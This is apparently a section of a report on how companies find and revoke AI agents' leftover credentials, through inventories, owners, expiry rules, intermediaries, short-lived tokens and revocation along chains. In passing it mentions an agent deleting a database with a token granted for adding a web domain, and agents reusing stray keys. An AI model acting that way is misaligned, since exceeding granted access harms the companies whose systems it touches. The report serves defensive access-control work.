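To remove its agents' leftover access, a company has to find it, establish that nobody needs it and revoke it without breaking anything else. In the earlier model, a company's stock of credentials settles at the number created each month multiplied by their average life in months, so a measure can shrink the stock by reducing either one. A measure can also reduce breadth, meaning how much each credential opens, which doesn't change the count but limits what a thief or a confused agent can do with any one credential.

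### Listing identities and grants

No single system records all of a company's access, so an inventory has to combine several sources. The directory lists registered agents, each outside service lists the OAuth grants it has issued, and a scanner can search code and settings files for keys. Logs show which accounts have recently made requests. For the expense agent, a complete entry would include its identity, its mailbox grant, its key for the accounting system and the employee who asked for them.

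Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that the basic compliance task for companies that provide agents in the EU is to make an exhaustive inventory of each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A provider can list what its product can connect to, but only the customer can list the access grants its staff approved.

Comparing two lists of grants gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose the directory and the services' settings show 300 grants, a month of logs shows 200 in use, and 150 appear in both. The first list then contains three quarters of the grants in the logs. If it is equally complete for all other grants, the company has about 300 ÷ 0.75 = 400. About 100 are missing from the first list, and 50 of those are missing from the logs too. The true total is probably higher, because an abandoned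 grant is less likely than others to appear in either list.

An inventory will miss an agent that runs on a laptop under an employee's own account. By itself, it also doesn't remove any access or change how credentials are created, how long they last or how much they can reach. Cloudflare had a list of its leaked credentials in 2023 and still misjudged four of them. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (October 2026) summarised coverage of an event held by SailPoint, which sells identity software, and reported that the focus had moved from finding agents to acting on what was found.

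### Naming an owner

A list of agents' access is more useful when each entry names a person who can explain what the access is for. The company can ask that person every few months whether the agent still needs it. If the person answers honestly and somebody acts on the answer, the company removes leftover access sooner.

Owners change jobs, so the company needs a successor for each one. An owner with 40 agents may confirm them all without checking them. The owner also has the same reason as the administrator with the unexplained key to leave access alone.

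Some agents have no obvious owner. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. Existing frameworks cannot represent whose permissions apply. Removing the agent is also a problem, because none of the twelve can confirm that the other eleven have finished with it.

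### End dates and idle limits

An end date takes effect even if everybody forgets about the grant. When the employee approves the expense agent's access to the mailbox, the mail service could set the approval to expire in three months, after which the refresh token would stop working. If the invented company that creates 200 credentials a month gave each one a three-month limit and renewed none, its total would level off at 600.

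But owners will renew some grants, and may do so by habit. If each period lasts T months and owners renew a share r of the grants that come due, the average grant lasts T/(1 − r) months. With three-month periods, renewing half gives an average of 6 months. Renewing nine in ten gives 30 months, not much better than the 36 months the company had without a rule.

Idle limits, like those on refresh tokens, remove access that goes unused for a set time, so they miss any agent that keeps running. They also miss a forgotten credential that a thief is using. And they would wrongly remove the access of a program that prepares the annual tax return, unless the limit were longer than a year.

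| Rule | Average life | Total once it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 36 months | 7,200 |
| End date after 3 months, never renewed | 3 months | 600 |
| End date after 3 months, half renewed each time | 6 months | 1,200 |
| End date after 3 months, nine in ten renewed each time | 30 months | 6,000 |
| Idle limit of 3 months | 17.4 months | 3,480 |

The last row assumes that 60 percent of credentials fall idle when their two-month purpose ends, so they last five months, while programs keep using the other 40 percent for 36 months. The credentials that are still in use but no longer needed make up 2,880 of the 3,480, and only an end date or a person's decision would remove them.

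### Removal triggered by an event

Some events are good evidence that access is no longer needed, such as a project closing or an agent's owner leaving. When the personnel system records a resignation, the directory can disable the person's agents or assign them to someone else. This removes leftover access sooner, without a full access review.

The directory then has to pass the change to other systems. Booth and colleagues at NIST suggest SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, as one possible way to revoke agents' identities. They also list Next Generation Access Control, a standard that lets an event change access policy automatically.

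A new tool or a replacement model should trigger a review of the agent's access rather than automatic removal. The review may narrow the agent's permissions without ending them, so it reduces the scope of access more often than its duration.

An event can trigger the removal of access only if some system records it. Companies reliably record resignations, but hardly any record that an agent has finished a task, such as processing a batch of claims. The software that started the task could notify the authorisation server when the task ends, but it would need to distinguish a finished task from one waiting for someone's reply.

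### An intermediary that holds the secret

A company can also put an intermediary program between the agent and the services it uses. When the expense agent needs to search the mailbox, it asks the intermediary, which checks the request, adds the credential, forwards the request to the mail service and returns the result. The agent never receives the credential, so it can't copy it into a file or reveal it to a stranger, and the company creates fewer copies of it.

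*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes two such designs. MiniScope handles an agent's requests within a session without exposing a reusable credential to it. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credential carries out only an operation that matches the description. If such a custodian had held PocketOS's Railway token, approval to add a web domain would not have let the agent delete a database. The agent's access is narrower even when the underlying credential is as broad as before.

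The protection fails if the agent can find another key in a nearby file. The intermediary also has standing access to everything it serves, which makes it as attractive to thieves as Drift's store of tokens was. Unless someone revokes them, the credentials inside the intermediary last as long as they did in the agent's settings.

In March, the OpenID Foundation complained that most direct access to language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys. Companies therefore had to either let keys spread or run a gateway solely to keep keys away from agents, and some have installed gateways for this reason.

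### Short-lived tokens

Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group had seen companies store tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents to use. The foundation recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a cryptographic key that only its rightful holder has, so a thief can't use a stolen token without the key.

Both measures limit theft but leave the grant in place.

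The foundation also proposes "zero standing privilege", a form of just-in-time access. A gateway issues each token for one service, one minimal operation and a defined period, and the agent can't renew it without a new evaluation. How much this helps with leftover access depends on what the evaluation checks. The agent's access ends with the task if the evaluation checks whether the claims are still open. If it checks only whether the expense agent is on an approved list, the agent can keep getting new tokens after the task ends, which amounts to standing access.

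Short-lived tokens also give investigators more to reconstruct. The foundation therefore wants systems to log who issued each token, which agent received it, which person was behind the request, what the token allowed and for how long.

### From registration to retirement

An agent's identity can pass through four states. A registered agent has an entry listing its owner, purpose and permitted systems, but no credentials yet. An active agent can obtain and use credentials. A suspended agent can do neither, but its grants stay on record so an administrator can restore them. A retired agent has permanently lost its grants and keys, and the company keeps only a record of what it was and did. ABT Labs, in a design for agent registries, uses similar statuses and denies credentials to any agent without an entry.

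An administrator who is afraid to remove an old account because payroll might depend on it can suspend it and wait for complaints, a method called a scream test. If payroll fails, restoring the account takes minutes. The wait has to cover the longest gap between uses, so a month is enough for payroll but not for the annual tax return. A suspended account also needs a removal date, since anyone who reactivated it years later would bring back its old permissions.

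A sensible way to retire an agent is to stop its running instances, block new tokens, revoke refresh tokens and static keys at the services that issued them, remove its access grants, and then delete its identity. Deleting the identity first makes the grants harder to trace.

It is still unsettled what should count as one agent in this cycle. The OpenID Foundation lists as an open question whether an agent keeps its identity after an update, and Booth and colleagues ask whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or depend on the task. If every task had its own identity, the company could retire that identity when the task ended, and access granted for a job in March would not combine with access granted for another in June. But the company would then have to create thousands of identities and connect them in its logs. A fixed identity is easier to recognise, but it gathers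 permissions over time.

### Revocation along a chain

Retiring one agent may affect others that received access from it. Suppose an expense agent and an invoice agent share a receipt reader. If the company retires the expense agent and cuts off everything that depended on it, invoice processing stops too. If the company leaves the receipt reader alone, it may keep permissions it needed only for expenses.

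Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that treats delegation as a network of links and can revoke one link at a time. A shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of authorisation to it remains, so the receipt reader could keep working for the invoice agent. VERA requires an up-to-date record of every link, which few companies are likely to have if they can't yet list their agents.

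Revocation also takes longer to reach the end of a chain of agents. Suppose each agent exchanges its token for a new one-hour token to give to the next agent, and the server checks only that the old token hasn't expired. If the company revokes the original grant just after the first agent receives its token, that token still works for up to an hour, and the agent can exchange it just before it expires for one that lasts another hour. With k agents in the chain and tokens that last L hours, access can survive for up to k × L hours, or four hours for four agents with one-hour tokens. Without a limit on the number of exchanges, access can continue indefinitely. A server can keep the delay to one hour for a chain of any length by giving each new token the same expiry time as the old one.

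Leftover access is even harder to find and remove when a chain of agents crosses organisations. In the OpenID Foundation's example, a person's assistant contacts a vendor's customer-service agent, which contacts a delivery company's agent. The delivery company may be able to identify only the vendor's agent, not the person or their assistant. If the person withdraws permission, the assistant's provider can cancel its own tokens but not those the vendor or the delivery company issued.

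The OpenID Foundation suggests two ways for systems to learn that access has been revoked. Under its Shared Signals Framework, trusted systems send each other notices of security events, such as a revoked account. With introspection, a service asks the issuer whether a token is still valid before accepting it. Revocation then takes effect at the next request, but the check slows each request and fails when the issuer is unreachable. Both methods depend on every organisation in the chain taking part.

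Even complete revocation doesn't undo what an agent has already started. Zhou and Zhang note that delayed operations, such as a message waiting to be sent, may remain pending after the approval behind them ends. Someone has to cancel that message separately.

### The costs of removal

Reviewing the invented company's 7,200 credentials at 15 minutes each would take 1,800 hours, about a year of one person's work. Revoking them all at once would avoid the review but also remove the 400 or so that the company still needs.

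Starting with the broadest credentials makes better use of time, because a few of them can account for much of the total access. Companies can also remove access in stages. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of the system that decides which start-up software a PC will trust, where operators revoke trust in stages to avoid outages.

Controls also delay useful work. According to the foundation, identity teams report having days, not months, to give agents access to company systems, and they fall back on existing API keys because a proper OAuth set-up takes longer. Checking each request adds a smaller delay, but these delays add up. If each check takes a fifth of a second, an agent that makes 1,000 requests in a session waits more than three minutes.

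The least visible drawback is that people avoid the system. If registering an agent takes two weeks of forms, an employee can instead paste a personal password into an agent and start the same afternoon. The foundation warns that too much friction will drive people to insecure workarounds, and NIST observes that for consumers the "secure path" will also need to be the "easy path".

A strict rule can therefore leave more credentials in place than a lenient one if enough agents go unregistered. Suppose registered credentials last 3 months, but a share u of all credentials belongs to unregistered agents and lasts 36 months. The invented company's total then settles at 200 × [3(1 − u) + 36u], or 600 + 6,600u. That is 1,260 credentials if 10 percent are unregistered and 2,580 if 30 percent are. A simpler rule that everyone followed, with an average life of 12 months, would give 2,400, so the strict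 rule does worse once more than about 27 percent of credentials are unregistered. In practice the threshold may be lower, because the company can't inspect or revoke credentials it doesn't know about.

No one has published evidence on where that point lies for real companies. The survey found that 82 percent of organisations had unknown agents, but it doesn't separate people who avoided registration from people whose company had no registration process.

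### Missing before-and-after measurements

There also seems to be no published study that measures AI agents' leftover access before and after a company adopted any of these measures. The nearest evidence is indirect. Demir and colleagues counted working keys before and after sending warning emails, but those keys were exposed on websites, and the emails were not a company's own controls. The *CreepScope* test of permissions that expire with each step had only three runs.

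A useful study would count a company's grants, ask owners which grants were for purposes that had ended, introduce one measure in some departments, and count again in all of them six months later. It would also need to record broken services and new unregistered agents, since the official count could fall if the measure led people to stop registering their agents. Zhou and Zhang recommend that tests of access control examine both what agents do and what unauthorised effects remain possible. A test that records only agents' actions will miss leftover access until an agent uses it.

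### What official bodies have produced

NIST's work on agents' identities is the most directly relevant, but is at an early stage. Its February 2026 concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, consists mostly of questions, one of them about revocation. NIST intends to produce a practice guide, with example systems built in its own laboratories from commercial products. The first phase covers agents inside companies and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it is unlikely to settle how to revoke access across organisations.

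The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the description of a November conference talk. The talk still described the demonstration project as planned. NIST published its blog post on bad practices in August and a second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), in October. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" (SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI). NIST has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub on that page, but no practice guide.

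In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they advise government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The guidelines cover all kinds of tokens, not only those that agents use.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's announcement lists privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the risks. According to TechInformed, the guidance focuses on critical infrastructure and the defence sector, and privilege is one of its five areas of risk. The guidance is complete but voluntary.

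The OpenID Foundation makes the most specific proposals on removal. It warns that an agent may still have active refresh tokens after finishing its task, and it wants companies to be able to revoke one agent's identity immediately without affecting the person behind it or other agents. These are recommendations from a subgroup's answer to a NIST request for information, not a standard. Some of the parts they rely on already exist, including the Shared Signals Framework. Others are less mature, such as transaction tokens, which would carry the details of a request through a chain of agents and were not yet in wide use in March.

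The EU's AI Act applies to many agents without mentioning them by name. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or their use of tools. Several of the technical standards that will support the Act were still drafts.

### Existing practice or new mechanisms

NIST believes companies already have most of what they need. It describes many of the problems with agents' access as ones that have troubled identity management for decades, and says companies can already issue tightly limited tokens for specific services. It advises organisations to compare their practices with current standards before they deploy agents widely. The four breaches from 2023 to 2026 support NIST's view, since revoking old credentials in time would have stopped or limited all of them, and none required an AI agent to go wrong.

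Others think agents need a different credential model. In an opinion piece for the Cloud Security Alliance, Artis argues that companies should design credentials around agents' unpredictable and short-lived work instead of forcing agents into a model built for other software. Artis also wrote a design pattern for such credentials. A representative of the company Hushmesh commented under NIST's post that agents working across organisations need a new architectural foundation. Another reader objected that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

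The more detailed case starts from the premise that agents' actions are unpredictable. Zhou and Zhang point out that different plans for the same task can require different permissions, so nobody can specify the minimum in advance. The OpenID Foundation adds that today's frameworks mostly assume one identity per session, but an agent's session involves both the agent and a person.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. NIST lists several emerging standards that would extend OAuth to agents, and the foundation wants new work to build on OAuth. Surapani and colleagues write that none of the security principles in their review is new, but that existing mechanisms don't cover the combination of problems agents create.

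The established view is stronger for leftover access. Ending the expense agent's mailbox grant requires an owner, an end date and somebody who can revoke the grant, whether a language model or the nightly report was using it. New mechanisms matter more for detecting when a task has ended, noticing that a model has changed and revoking access along chains.

However, many companies still don't apply the established measures, which have been available for decades. A better token format won't help much if an employee still has to remember to remove access when the work is done. The measures most likely to work, old or new, end access by default and require employees who still need it to request an extension.
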